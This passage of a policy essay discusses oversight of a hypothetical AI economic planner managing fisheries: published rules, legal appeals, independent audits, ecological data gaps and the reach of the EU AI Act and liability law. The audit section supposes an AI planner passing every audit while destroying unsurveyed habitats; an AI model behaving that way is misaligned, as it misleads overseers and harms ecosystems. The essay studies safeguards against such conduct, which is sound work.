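A government could publish everything that determines the planner's choices, including its objective, constraints, discount rate and written instructions. People affected could then appeal against a particular decision or challenge the rules. In the British climate cases, for example, the campaigners could compare the plan with a number in the law, so they didn't have to prove that the minister had bad intentions.

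O'Neill and colleagues suggest that citizens' assemblies and direct votes should help decide what counts as enough. A threshold set this way has more legitimacy than one chosen by a programmer, but voters may still prefer cheap fish to a healthy stock. Publishing the rules also helps companies find loopholes, though this is probably worth accepting so that citizens can contest them.

Fish depend on people to bring legal challenges on their behalf. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty signed in 1998, gives environmental groups rights to information and access to justice. Those rights depend on governments keeping usable records. In 2019, the European Ombudsman found that the secrecy surrounding the EU's catch negotiations was maladministration. ClientEarth says ministers still don't publish the relevant documents as soon as national governments receive them.

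Appeals are also slow. The 2022 and 2024 climate rulings came years before the sixth carbon budget begins, so the government had time to revise its plan. A lawsuit over a collapsing fish stock might end after the last profitable fishing season, so courts would need the power to suspend the planner's decision while they heard the case.

### Outside audit

Auditors could inspect the planner's records, give it test cases and compare its reports with satellite images or surveys. They should also visit without warning and check that the program in use is still the one they approved. Essington and Melnychuk offer some indirect support for this. They found that catch shares reduced fishing intensity most in fisheries that target several species and have many observers at sea.

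It also matters who pays the auditors, as the bonuses paid to Soviet whaling inspectors showed. A levy on companies could finance a public fund that pays auditors, without letting each company choose its own.

An auditor can't detect damage without knowing what the ecosystem looked like before. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes well-known gaps in ecological data across time, places and species. In its review of more than 8,500 studies on AI and sustainability, most research sites were in richer countries, and Niger didn't appear at all. An AI planner could pass every audit while destroying habitats in places where nobody has counted the species. Governments could require a survey before the planner may approve any large change to an area.

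### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list doesn't include economic planning, setting prices, awarding public contracts or allocating catch limits.

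An AI planner could still count as high-risk because of a particular task it performs. The list covers safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that decide who receives public benefits. Software that runs a fishing fleet might count as high-risk if it assigns work to crew members based on their behaviour, but not because of its effect on the fish.

The Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as uses already listed. Adding economic planning as a new area would require new legislation.

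Environmental protection does appear elsewhere in the Act. It is among the aims in Article 1, and the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3 includes serious harm to the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to the authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had a similar duty since August 2025, and it could apply if a planner ran on one of their models. These reporting duties mainly reveal damage after it happens.

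The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, unless they qualify for an exemption for open-source models. It encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability but sets no cap on AI's energy use, water use or emissions.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. This resembles the proposal for human approval, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each irreversible action. People can also demand an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect their health, safety or fundamental rights, but that right doesn't cover a decision that affects only a river.

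Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. The Act's original bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025.

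Companies that use AI remain subject to ordinary environmental law. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, for example, can require a business to repair serious damage to protected species, water or land, whether a person or an AI made the decision. But it covers widespread pollution only if authorities can link the damage to particular businesses. That would be difficult if thousands of automated firms had each drawn a little water from the same river.
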